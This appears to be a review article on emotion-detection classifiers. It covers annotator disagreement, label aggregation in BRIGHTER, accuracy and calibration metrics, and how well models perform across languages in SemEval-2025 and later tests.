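Much of the readers' difficulty was in working out what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues measured how similar each reader's description of the event was to the author's, then divided the answers into four equal groups by similarity. Readers' F1 rose from 0.34 in the least similar group to 0.61 in the most similar. One author had posted a picture to commemorate a mother who had died. The reader who guessed that someone had died chose sadness. The other two chose joy, one because they saw a son with his mother and the other because they saw a mother who was proud of something.

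Similar gaps appear outside social media. In the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants and outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on what other speakers said they had felt. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, agreement on recorded monologues was about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and close to 0 for how calm or excited the speaker was. For pleasantness, the best model reached 0.8 on monologues that an LLM had judged highly personally important to the speaker. If the same is true of posts, outsiders may read emotions about personally important events, such as a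 parent's death, more accurately than emotions about minor ones, such as a late bus.

### From several opinions to one label

Annotators disagree, but a classifier normally needs one answer for each post and emotion. In BRIGHTER, the collection of datasets in 28 languages, annotators rated every emotion as absent (0), slight (1), moderate (2) or high (3). Muhammad and colleagues count an emotion as present if two conditions hold:

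- at least two annotators gave it a rating of 1 or more
- the mean rating, (A<sub>1</sub> + … + A<sub>N</sub>) / N, is greater than 0.5, where A<sub>i</sub> is annotator i's rating and N is the number of annotators.

Suppose five people rate the anger in a post as 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Only two of them see anger, but the mean is 0.6, so the post counts as angry. It would not count as angry under a majority vote. If the last rating were 1 instead of 2, the mean would be 0.4 and the post would not count as angry under the mean rule either. The mean rule therefore lets a minority determine the label when its members rate the emotion highly enough.

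The number of annotators also matters, and in BRIGHTER it ranges from two per text in Tatar to as many as 30 in English. The table shows how likely a post is to receive the anger label under BRIGHTER's rule if 40% of readers would see slight anger in it, the others would see none, and the team picks its annotators at random.

| Annotators | Ratings of 1 needed | Chance of the label *anger* |
|---|---|---|
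| 2 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 32% |
| 30 | 16 | 10% |

A panel of three annotators would label this post as angry about twice as often as a panel of four. In BRIGHTER, Swahili texts have three annotators and Marathi texts have four, so faint anger could be labeled more often in Swahili even if readers of both languages perceived it equally. Clear cases aren't affected, because nearly everyone sees the emotion and gives it a high rating. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same number of annotators for every language, or by working with the individual ratings, which the BRIGHTER team has published.

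### Stable labels can still be wrong about the author

Muhammad and colleagues use the *split-half class match percentage* to estimate how much the combined labels would change if different people had rated the texts. They randomly divide each text's ratings into two halves, work out a label from each half, and calculate the percentage of texts for which the two labels match. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. Agreement between annotators gives little information about this kind of change because it measures how often two people give the same answer.

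BRIGHTER reports scores above 60% and describes them as high. This seems generous, since at 60% two halves of the annotator panel disagree on four texts in ten. Some of these disagreements are small, because the labels are levels of intensity and the halves may differ only between slight and moderate anger. A full panel is also more stable than half of one. However, the percentage isn't corrected for chance, and for a rare emotion two halves will usually match because both mark it as absent.

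Adding annotators makes the combined label more stable without making individuals agree more. Suppose that 70% of all readers would choose joy for the picture of the dead mother and 30% would choose sadness. Two readers picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), however many the team hires. The majority vote behaves differently:

| Readers in each panel | Majority for joy | Majority for sadness | Two panels give the same label |
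|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 97% |

With 25 readers, the label is almost perfectly repeatable and almost always *joy*, although the author was mourning. A single reader had a 30% chance of recognizing that, while the large panel has a 2% chance. Adding readers removes random differences between them from the label, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share. A high split-half score is therefore good evidence that a label captures what readers in general perceive, but not that the author would accept it.

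### Whose judgement should count?

Li and colleagues argue that researchers who want to know an author's emotions should not rely on other people's labels. Posts leave out much of what the author felt, and readers fill the gaps with their own assumptions. A classifier trained on readers' labels learns those assumptions as if they were facts about the author. This could cause harm if, for example, a therapeutic chatbot fails to recognize distress because the user expresses it in an unusual way.

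Others treat perceived emotion as worth measuring for its own sake. People write posts for readers, and whether readers take offence, offer comfort or share a post depends on what they see in it. Perceived emotion is BRIGHTER's stated target, so the label *joy* for the picture of the mother could be correct by that standard. Li and colleagues themselves accept outside annotators for detecting toxic comments and hate speech, where a range of perceptions is useful.

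Some posts contain no trace of what the author felt, and a classifier given only the post cannot learn to detect those feelings. But readers also overlook clues that are present. A model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on authors' labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 on the posts in Mult2EMo, significantly better than individual readers, though not significantly better than their majority vote. A model can evidently learn from authors' labels to use at least some clues that a typical reader misses.

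Authors' reports have faults too. Two members of Li's team checked all 729 posts, with a senior colleague settling disagreements, and judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels could not reasonably fit the post. Some of those authors may have clicked carelessly, while others may have felt something that didn't show in the post. The team kept the labels because no outsider can tell which happened. Bagdon and colleagues warn that the accounts they collected from authors may suffer from faulty memory and a wish to look good. Because each post has only one author, researchers also cannot average out a mistake or calculate a split-half score.

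When authors are asked what they felt may also affect their answers. El-Tawil and colleagues compared two collections of recorded speech. In one, speakers rated themselves right after talking. Their ratings of pleasantness agreed only moderately with those of observers (0.30), and their ratings of excitement did not agree at all. In the other, speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement was 0.78 for pleasantness and 0.56 for excitement. The speakers in the second collection were acting, which could also explain the difference. But someone who watches a recording of themselves is partly an observer, and so is someone who rereads an old post for a study. Labels that authors give months later may therefore be closer to perceived emotion than labels they give right after posting.

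These faults are a reason to collect authors' labels carefully. They do not make readers' labels a measure of what authors felt. The dispute largely disappears once a study says which emotion it is about:

| Research question | Emotion to measure | Suitable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Did people feel more afraid after an earthquake? | Experienced | Authors' reports of their feelings, preferably from the time of posting |
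| Do women and men show anger online equally often? | Expressed | Authors' reports of what they meant to convey |
| How hostile does a debate seem to the people following it? | Perceived | Ratings by members of the audience |
| Do posts that sound angry spread further? | Perceived | Ratings by people who might share them |

Hashtags can supply training examples of expressed emotion, but they make a poor test set for any of these questions because people who tag their feelings are probably not typical users.

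Many researchers who study public mood answer questions like the one about the earthquake with a classifier trained on readers' labels. Their results would be easier to defend if they reported how many posts readers would call fearful instead of how many people were afraid.

Researchers who compare groups must also decide who the readers should be. Annotators who shared an author's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions the author had ticked, and the others found 24%. If all the annotators come from one group, they may miss more of what the other group expresses. Even researchers who study perceived emotion need to specify whose perception they are measuring, because British and Nigerian readers may disagree about the anger in Nigerian posts.

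## How is a classifier's accuracy tested?

Developers keep some labelled posts back for testing, whoever supplied the labels. A common split uses 80% of the posts for training, 10% for decisions such as where to set the thresholds, and 10% for a final test. The classifier labels the *held-out* test posts, and the developers compare its labels with the reference labels.

The test is fair only if the held-out posts are new to the classifier. Retweets can put the same text in both the training set and the test set, so Piccolo and colleagues kept all copies of a text in the same set when they made their own splits. Rare emotions can also strongly affect the score. Two test sets of Facebook posts had more than 400 posts each, but one contained a single fearful post and the other contained two. Macro-F1 counts rare emotions as much as common ones, so leaving fear out raised every system's score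 on these sets by 0.10 to 0.19.

### What a macro-F1 score leaves out

Macro-F1 doesn't show which emotions a classifier confuses. Piccolo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on 2,034 GoEmotions comments with the grouped label *joy*. Jev labelled 15% of them as anger and 8% as sadness, compared with 6% and 2% for a small model fine-tuned on GoEmotions. Jev's F1 for joy was still above 0.8, but a study of public mood would count the mislabelled comments as anger or sadness.

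F1 also gives no indication of how far errors cancel out in a total. Suppose that three classifiers label the same 1,000 posts, of which 100 are angry:

| | Marked as angry | Correctly marked | Missed | Wrongly marked | F1 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 48 | 52 | 12 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Classifier B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Classifier C | 180 | 84 | 16 | 96 | 0.60 | 18% |

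All three classifiers have the same F1, but C labels three times as many posts angry as A does. B labels the correct share of posts angry because it misses as many angry posts as it wrongly labels angry. These errors balance only when 10% of the posts are angry. If 30% were angry and B's error rates stayed the same, it would label 21% angry.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) compared 880 combinations of LLM, prompt and scoring method on 189 interviews. Two randomly chosen combinations that both met a standard of accuracy disagreed about 40% of the participants, on average, with one flagging the person and the other not. How many people a combination flagged depended mainly on how much it overrated symptoms on average.

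Researchers can directly check the share of posts a classifier assigns to each category by comparing it with the share in a hand-labelled sample. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) did this for sentiment in 1,000 tweets. Two models gave different shares of positive and negative tweets, and even the more accurate one overstated the positive share and understated the negative share.

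### Can the probabilities be trusted?

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the posts to which it gives joy a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be joyful. To measure this, researchers sort the posts into bins by the probability of the chosen emotion and compute the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − mean probability<sub>b</sub>|

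Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of posts in bin b and N is the total. Piccolo and colleagues found an average error of about 0.13 for small models tested on held-out posts from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.20 to 0.23 on other datasets. The models were overconfident, and prompted LLMs can be too. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), six open models gave their answers average probabilities of 0.92 to 0.998 but were right 71% to 84% of the time.

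*Temperature scaling* reduces overconfidence by dividing all of a model's scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. For the small models, the best number averaged 2.8. Dividing by 2.8 would lower the softmax probability of joy for the bakery post from 0.89 to 0.58. Joy remains the most likely emotion, so a count of single labels doesn't change, but a sum of probabilities does. Choosing the best number for a new source requires labelled posts from that source. Piccolo and colleagues cut the error on other datasets to 0.06 with such posts, but the error was still 0.10 to 0.12 when they chose the number on the model's original dataset.

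In multi-label classification, most emotions are absent from most posts, which can make calibration look better than it is. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* that some common ways of forming bins understate calibration error, and they propose giving equal weight to cases with and without a label. For example, if 1% of posts express pride, a model that gives every post a 1% chance of expressing it is perfectly calibrated and estimates the total correctly, but it can't identify which posts those are. It would also report 1% for a group in which 3% of posts express pride.

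### Testing on other datasets and platforms

Held-out posts usually come from the same source and the same annotators as the training posts, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on another platform. In the BamNLP Emotion Hub, published in November 2026, Klinger therefore tested models on one another's datasets wherever the labels allowed it. A typical model's macro-F1 was 65% of that of a model trained on the target dataset when its own training dataset and the target dataset contained the same kind of text, such as tweets, and 53% when they did not.

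Some of this loss comes from different labelling conventions, such as what counts as surprise or "no emotion". A model's score on its own dataset also depends on how the labels were made. In Klinger's tests, these scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 and were highest for datasets whose labels followed almost directly from the text, such as sentences constructed to express a given emotion.

Training on many datasets helped, but testing was still necessary. Klinger's general model, trained on all the hub's human-labelled datasets, had an average macro-F1 of 0.51 on held-out texts from those datasets. On 300 newly annotated texts from sources such as chatbot requests, novels and headlines, it scored 0.35.

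Even a good average score across many datasets is a poor guide to how a classifier will do on a new one. Across ten datasets, Jev scored on average only 0.01 lower than a small model fine-tuned on each. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a dataset outside their study, Jev could score anywhere from 0.22 lower than the small model to 0.20 higher.

### How high can a score go?

When readers disagree about a post, no classifier can match them all. In *A Battle of Opinions*, Jayanetti (2025) had six people label 100 tweets mentioning part of a South African township as positive, negative or neutral. Even with only these three sentiment categories, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. Jayanetti also compared three sentiment tools with the majority vote of the six people. Kappa was 0.73 for a RoBERTa model, and 0.40 and 0.37 for two simpler tools, VADER and TextBlob. On average,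 RoBERTa agreed better with individual people (0.53) than they did with one another (0.38).

It would be wrong to conclude that the model reads tweets better than people do. A majority vote removes individual quirks, so a model that has learned the typical reading can match it more closely than any one person does. Suppose everyone agrees on 60 of 100 posts, and readers split 70 to 30 on the other 40. The best possible model always gives the more common answer:

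| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One reader with another | 83% |
| Best model with one reader | 88% |
| Best model with the majority of 3 readers | 91% |
| Best model with the majority of 25 readers | 99% |

The highest meaningful score depends on how many people labelled each post and can be well above the agreement between two people. A model that clearly exceeds this limit was probably trained on the test posts or fitted to the habits of those particular annotators.

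To compare a model fairly with people, researchers can hold out one rater and measure how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining raters. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* (2017), the DeepMoji model matched the average sentiment rating of at least nine people on 82.4% of non-neutral tweets, more often than a single held-out person did. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), however, held-out raters beat LLMs in six comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha.

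Low agreement between people can come from poor annotation as well as from ambiguous posts. For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), researchers had about 15% of the tweets labelled a second time, by the same annotator or a different one. They concluded that checking for frequent self-contradiction is a good way to spot low-quality annotators. Better instructions can also improve agreement. In *What About Emotions?* (2025), annotators with detailed guidelines reached an average kappa of 0.69 on emotions in app reviews.

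Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate ambiguity from model error by giving the test texts to new annotators. If people disagree with the reference labels at rate h and the model disagrees at rate m, they attribute a share h / (h + m) of the model's errors to ambiguity in the task. For example, if h is 10% and m is 15%, the share is 40%. The formula uses only the two rates, so the result is the same even if the model fails on posts that every person finds easy. Comparing which posts people and the model get wrong would be more informative.

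Some researchers test only on posts that annotators clearly agree on. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) points out that this selects easier cases and inflates accuracy. It can also exclude a larger share of some groups of posts than of others. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators agreed unanimously on the sentiment of 69% of Facebook posts but only 48% of YouTube posts.

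### Can agreement between models replace human labels?

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers run several classifiers and trust the labels on which they agree. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) applied three emotion classifiers to 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. To assess the labels' reliability, it measured agreement between the classifiers on a sample of 60,551 posts. Kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the emotion and the pair of classifiers. One classifier, trained on GoEmotions, labelled 83% of posts as neutral.

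At least two of the three classifiers agreed on 77.7% of posts in the full collection, and all three agreed on 24.6%. The kappas don't support Hemmatian and colleagues' description of the posts with a majority label as reliably categorized. If the other two classifiers each labelled a random half of the posts as neutral, at least two of the three would agree on "neutral" for 66% of posts by chance. The collection includes each model's scores, so researchers can at least check whether a result depends on the classifier.

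Agreement would be better evidence if the models made independent errors. Suppose two classifiers decide whether posts are angry, and each is wrong on 20% of them:

| | Both wrong | Classifiers agree | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Mostly shared errors | 15% | 90% | 83% |

Classifiers that share errors agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy. Models trained on the same posts are likely to share errors because they learn the same mistakes from the labels. If annotators mistook a dialect expression for anger, every model trained on their labels may make the same mistake. Shared pretraining text can also lead to shared errors. All three ISAAC classifiers are based on versions of RoBERTa.

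Different methods can misclassify the same texts. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) compared hand-written rules with the LLM Claude Sonnet 5.5 on administrative texts. The rules differed from the reference labels on 14% of texts and the LLM on 11%. Both differed on 8%, compared with the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent, so some texts are probably hard for any method.

LLMs also tend to agree with one another more than with other kinds of model. On new texts, Klinger found an average kappa of 0.49 between LLMs and 0.28 between LLMs and his general model. In a study of astronomy questions, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa was about 0.6 between models but 0.17 between two people. Agreement between models cannot replace a test against human labels, though disagreement is a useful warning that at least one model is wrong.

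### Testing before a comparison of groups

A single accuracy score for all posts can hide different error rates in the groups a researcher wants to compare. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example from the evaluation of chatbots, using another LLM's labels as the reference. An automatic scorer's precision was 0.79 in one experimental condition and 0.97 in another. Each figure rests on only about 30 responses, so chance may explain much of the difference. Before comparing groups, researchers need:

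- **A random sample from each group.** It should come from the posts that the study will count, after the same filtering. A sample of posts the classifier marked as angry gives its precision, but not how many angry posts it missed.
- **Competent annotators.** They should know the group's language, dialect and slang, and label the posts without seeing the classifier's answers. Each group needs the same instructions and the same number of annotators per post.
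- **Separate error rates.** Researchers should report the true and false positive rates for every emotion in every group, with their uncertainty.

Suppose a classifier finds 35 of the 50 angry posts in a sample, so its estimated true positive rate is 0.70. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n posts is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50 angry posts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 0.065. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.57 to 0.83. For 500 angry posts, the standard error is 0.020 and the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.74, about a third as wide.

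If 10% of posts are angry, researchers must label 500 random posts per group to find about 50 angry ones. The table adds a false positive rate of 0.10 and shows the margin of error for the difference between two groups of equal sample size.

| Random posts per group | Angry posts | True positive rate | False positive rate | Margin for the difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.57–0.83 | 0.07–0.13 | ±0.18 |
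| 5,000 | 500 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.09–0.11 | ±0.06 |

With 50 angry posts per group, a test could easily miss a real difference between true positive rates of 0.70 and 0.55. The false positive rate has less uncertainty, but it applies to nine times as many posts. In the smaller sample, its uncertainty alone could shift the observed rate of anger by 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with 1.3 points for uncertainty in the true positive rate. These intervals assume that the reference labels are correct and the posts are independent. Several posts by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people.

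Rare emotions require far more labelling. If fear occurs in 2.5% of posts, finding 500 fearful posts in each group requires labelling about 20,000 random posts per group. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling more of the posts that the classifier marked as showing the emotion, then weighting the results to restore the original proportions. The classifier in the first example marked 16% of posts as angry. A sample of 250 of those posts would include about 109 angry ones, compared with 25 in a random sample of 250. But 250 unmarked posts would include only about nine angry ones, and the estimate of how many angry posts the classifier misses would depend on those nine.

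## How much does accuracy vary between languages?

A classifier's accuracy can vary widely between languages. In a 2025 competition, the best macro-F1 score was 0.90 for Russian and 0.33 for Emakhuwa, a Bantu language of northern Mozambique. The gap comes partly from the languages themselves and partly from the texts and labels in each test set.

### Universal Joy and XLM-EMO

Facebook users can tag a post with a feeling, such as "feeling excited". *Universal Joy* (Lamprinidis, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) used these tags to label more than 530,000 public posts from 2014 in 18 languages. The labels therefore come from the people who wrote the posts and are closest to expressed emotion. The researchers grouped the tags into anger, anticipation, fear, joy and sadness, counting "excited" and "hopeful" as anticipation. More than half of the posts were in English, and only 869 were in Bengali.

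The team fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT. Macro-F1 averaged 0.51 over five languages when the model was trained on about 2,900 posts in the test language. It averaged 0.35 with the same number of posts from one other language, and 0.40 with a mixture of the other languages. A program that marks every emotion in every post would score about 0.30, which means that much of what the model learned did not carry over between languages.

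Thirteen languages had too few posts for training. On these, a model trained on 102,000 posts in five languages did about as well as one trained on 284,000 posts in English alone, so using more languages made up for having fewer posts. For the Indo-European languages in this group, such as German and Hindi, the model transferred from other languages did slightly better than a simple word-based model trained on the language's own posts (0.38 against 0.35). For the others, such as Thai and Vietnamese, it did slightly worse (0.34 against 0.37).

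*XLM-EMO* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) combines existing datasets in 19 languages and keeps only the labels joy, anger, fear and sadness. Its French and German texts are machine translations of Spanish tweets, and its Hindi texts are a machine translation of GoEmotions. Muhammad and colleagues say more than ten of the languages were translated, but *XLM-EMO* lists only these three.

The largest XLM-EMO model averaged 0.86 on held-out texts. Versions trained without Arabic, English or Vietnamese scored 0.81, 0.82 and 0.77 respectively on the missing language, compared with 0.91, 0.83 and 0.84 for models built for each of those languages. These figures are hardly comparable with Universal Joy's much lower scores, because labels chosen by the people who wrote the posts are harder to predict, and fear is so rare in the Facebook posts that a few mistakes can move the average. On comments and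 tweets from other collections, XLM-EMO scored between 0.62 and 0.73.

Bianchi and colleagues looked for emotion datasets in African languages and found none.

### BRIGHTER and the 2025 competition

BRIGHTER filled much of that gap. It contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages from seven language families, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, or as neutral. Crowdsourcing platforms supplied annotators for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar. The platforms have few speakers of many of the other languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited people directly. Three people labelled all the Swahili texts, while 122 shared the English ones.

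The team collected emotional writing from whatever sources it could find. The English and German texts come from Reddit and the Chinese ones from Weibo, but the Yoruba texts are news, the Afrikaans texts are speeches, and the Algerian Arabic texts are sentences from a translated novel.

For SemEval-2025 Task 11, Muhammad and colleagues added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, which brought the total to 32 languages. More than 700 people registered, and 93 teams described their systems. The competition had three tracks:

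- **Track A:** mark the emotions in a text, with labelled training texts in the same language (28 languages).
- **Track B:** rate the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 3 (11 languages).
- **Track C:** mark the emotions without any labelled texts in the test language, using other languages instead (32 languages).

The table shows the best macro-F1 scores in Tracks A and C for some of the languages.

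| Language | Source of texts | Annotators per text | With training texts in the language | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 4–5 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | Social media | 3–10 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| Marathi | Written for the dataset | 4 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| Spanish (Latin American) | Social media | 5 | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| English | Social media | 5–30 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
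| German | Social media | 7 | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| Igbo | News, social media | 3 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Portuguese (Mozambican) | News, social media | 3 | 0.548 | 0.555 |
| Yoruba | News | 3 | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | News, social media | 3 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | Translated from Mozambican Portuguese | 3 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

The team Pai won Track A in 20 of the 28 languages. It combined the answers of five LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and fine-tuned two of the smaller ones. Deepwave, which won most of Track C, fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's Gemma 2 for each test language, using the labelled texts from all the other languages.

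Training on texts in the test language made little difference for English, Spanish or Hindi. It mattered more for Yoruba and Emakhuwa, and most for Kinyarwanda, where the best score was 0.657 with such training and 0.508 without it. Different teams entered the tracks with and without these texts, so the score differences are only a rough measure of how much the training helped.

In Track B, the best systems' correlation with the annotators' ratings ranged from 0.65 for Algerian Arabic to 0.93 for Russian.

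Accuracy also varies between emotions within a language. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2026) reports that one entrant's system had an F1 of 0.61 on sadness but 0.21 on anger in Yoruba. In Emakhuwa, the system identified no joyful texts correctly.

### Scores from 2026

In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, on nine of the BRIGHTER languages. They fine-tuned three versions of each model on labelled texts from seven of these languages and combined the versions' predictions by vote. Both models averaged 0.53, compared with 0.63 for the 2025 winners in the same languages. The models beat the winner only in Mozambican Portuguese, where they scored 0.56 and 0.58. Both scored just 0.19 in Emakhuwa, and they scored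 0.27 and 0.30 in Zulu.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen assigned no emotion label to about 97% of the Emakhuwa texts and 86% of the Zulu ones. Annotators had found an emotion in 54% of the Emakhuwa texts. The prompt asked for a label only when the evidence was compelling, which may have increased the number of texts left unlabelled. Researchers relying on this output would have concluded that people writing in Emakhuwa express almost no emotion.

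These two models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. In the November 2026 tests by Piccolo and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.79 on English tweets and 0.80 on Spanish tweets about the same events, so the gap between major languages may now be small. But all five languages tested are European, so the results are weak evidence about accuracy in Swahili or Emakhuwa.

Another recent benchmark, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), covers emotional responses that differ between cultures. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 0.69 on its English texts, 0.58 on the Spanish ones and only 0.12 on the Swahili ones, even though the reference included the annotators' two most common labels.

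### Why do scores fall?

Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese can be compared unusually directly because the Emakhuwa texts in BRIGHTER are checked translations of the Portuguese ones, with nearly the same content and mix of labels. Team Pai scored 0.548 on the Portuguese texts and 0.255 on the Emakhuwa ones. Deepwave, which trained its model for each language without labelled texts in that language, scored 0.555 and 0.210. The translators may have weakened some of the emotion, but most of the gap is probably due to the models' poor handling of Emakhuwa.

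The most likely reason for the low accuracy in Emakhuwa is that there is very little pretraining text in the language. Muhammad and colleagues tested mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, on each of the 28 languages after training it on others. It scored between 0.10 and 0.12 on Igbo, Yoruba and Emakhuwa, compared with an average of 0.32. All three are missing from the web text used to pretrain it.

Training on related languages can partly make up for a lack of text in the target language. A model trained on other Germanic languages scored 0.51 on Swedish, about the same as the best LLM in the BRIGHTER tests. Emakhuwa's relatives have little data, and this kind of training helped its family, Niger-Congo, the least. In Universal Joy, transfer also worked better between closely related languages. The rank correlation with macro-F1 was 0.57 for closeness in the family tree and 0.27 for similarity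 in word order.

Script seems to matter less. In the tests by Shernazarov and colleagues, Emakhuwa and Zulu, which use the Latin alphabet, had the lowest scores, and Marathi, which uses Devanagari, had the highest. But script can matter when it is unusual for the language. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, but Bianchi and colleagues left out a collection of such posts because XLM-R's pretraining text contained little Hindi in that form.

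There is little evidence on how **code-switching**, or mixing languages within a post, affects accuracy. One Facebook post in Universal Joy begins "We love you guys" and continues in Dutch. Lamprinidis and colleagues wondered whether shared words like these explained why training on one language helped with another. If so, a model that only counts words should also have transferred well, but it mostly scored no better than marking every emotion. They did not separately measure accuracy on mixed posts. They also dropped posts unless at least two of three language detectors agreed, which probably removed many of the most mixed ones.

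Translating a post before classifying it can change the emotion it expresses. The Spanish exclamation "¡qué fuerte!" can express shock, outrage or admiration, but an English translation can usually convey only one. Emotion words may also differ in meaning between languages, which is a separate problem from accuracy.

### Prompts in English

Muhammad and colleagues had five LLMs label posts using instructions in English or in the language of the posts, and English instructions usually gave better results. The difference was especially large for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa with Dolly and Llama 3.3, the two models that were worst at following instructions in those languages. For Algerian Arabic, however, Qwen2.5 did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

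The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. The team asked about each emotion separately, using three versions of the same yes-or-no question. Across these versions, macro-F1 on the English texts ranged from 0.37 to 0.45 for Dolly and from 0.62 to 0.66 for Llama. If researchers write a separate prompt for each language, the prompts alone could cause a difference of that size between two languages.

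The newest models appear less sensitive to the prompt's language, at least in major languages. Piccolo and colleagues normally gave their instructions in Italian. Switching to German, Spanish or French to match the posts changed the average macro-F1 of GPT-6 Luna and two decision models by less than 0.01. The same may not hold for Hausa, so it is safest to test several prompts on labelled posts in each language.

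### Why the scores are not a ranking of languages

Models may have scored higher in Marathi than in English in the competition because the Marathi texts were easier to classify, not because the models understand Marathi better. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi and Marathi texts specifically for BRIGHTER, as emotive sentences on a given topic such as family. Someone who sets out to write a sad sentence is likely to make the sadness obvious. Exactly one emotion applies to 77% of the Hindi test texts and 69% of the Marathi ones, compared with 39% of the English ones.

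The frequency of each emotion also affects the scores. Every Spanish text in BRIGHTER expresses at least one emotion, while half of the Swahili test texts express none. On average, each of the six emotions applies to about 22% of the Spanish texts and 9% of the Swahili ones. If all six emotions were equally common within each language, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both languages would have an F1 of 0.74 for Spanish and 0.57 for Swahili. That difference is more than a third of the gap between the winning scores.

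The cause of a low score can be hard to find. The Igbo and Swahili datasets both combine tweets with BBC headlines and have three annotators per text. Swahili has far more text online, yet its best score was 0.386, compared with 0.600 for Igbo, so a lack of pretraining text can't explain the gap. The larger share of neutral texts in Swahili may explain some of it, and so may the labels, which all depend on the same three people.

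The set of emotions also differs slightly between languages. BRIGHTER leaves out disgust for English and surprise for Afrikaans because too few texts expressed them. Dropping surprise would raise the German macro-F1 in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task 11* from 0.60 to 0.68. Annotator panels of different sizes also label faint emotions at different rates under BRIGHTER's rule, described earlier.

Differences in accuracy within one language can be larger than most differences between languages. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.85 on German Reddit posts from BRIGHTER but 0.50 on German Facebook posts from Universal Joy. The near-absence of fear in the Facebook posts explains only part of this gap.

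### Labelled texts from the language itself

A small model fine-tuned on a few thousand local labels can outperform a much larger model. The table shows the best macro-F1 in each language for small models that Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned on that language and for LLMs that they prompted with eight examples.

| Language | Training texts | Small fine-tuned model | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
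| Hausa | 2,145 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Kinyarwanda | 2,451 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Yoruba | 2,992 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Swahili | 3,307 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Emakhuwa | 1,551 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The labelled texts helped greatly in Kinyarwanda but hardly at all in Emakhuwa. A model can learn from labelled texts which wording goes with which emotion, but 1,551 texts are too few for it to learn a language.

Shernazarov and colleagues also gained the most from training on labelled texts. Fine-tuning on the combined texts of seven languages raised Qwen's average score from 0.41 to 0.50, while training three specialist models instead of one added less than 0.02. The score for Zulu rose from 0.14 to 0.27, although none of the training texts were in Zulu. The score for Marathi, where Qwen already did well, fell by about 0.02.

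### Borrowing labels from other languages

Researchers without labelled data in their target language can train on a related language, but the gain is uncertain. For one of the two small models that Piccolo and colleagues tested, training on data in the same language as the test posts raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.04 over training on another language. For XLM-EMO, it made no difference. Fine-tuning on a single unsuitable dataset can even lower the score. The public XLM-EMO model averaged 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after fine-tuning on a dataset other than the one it was tested on.

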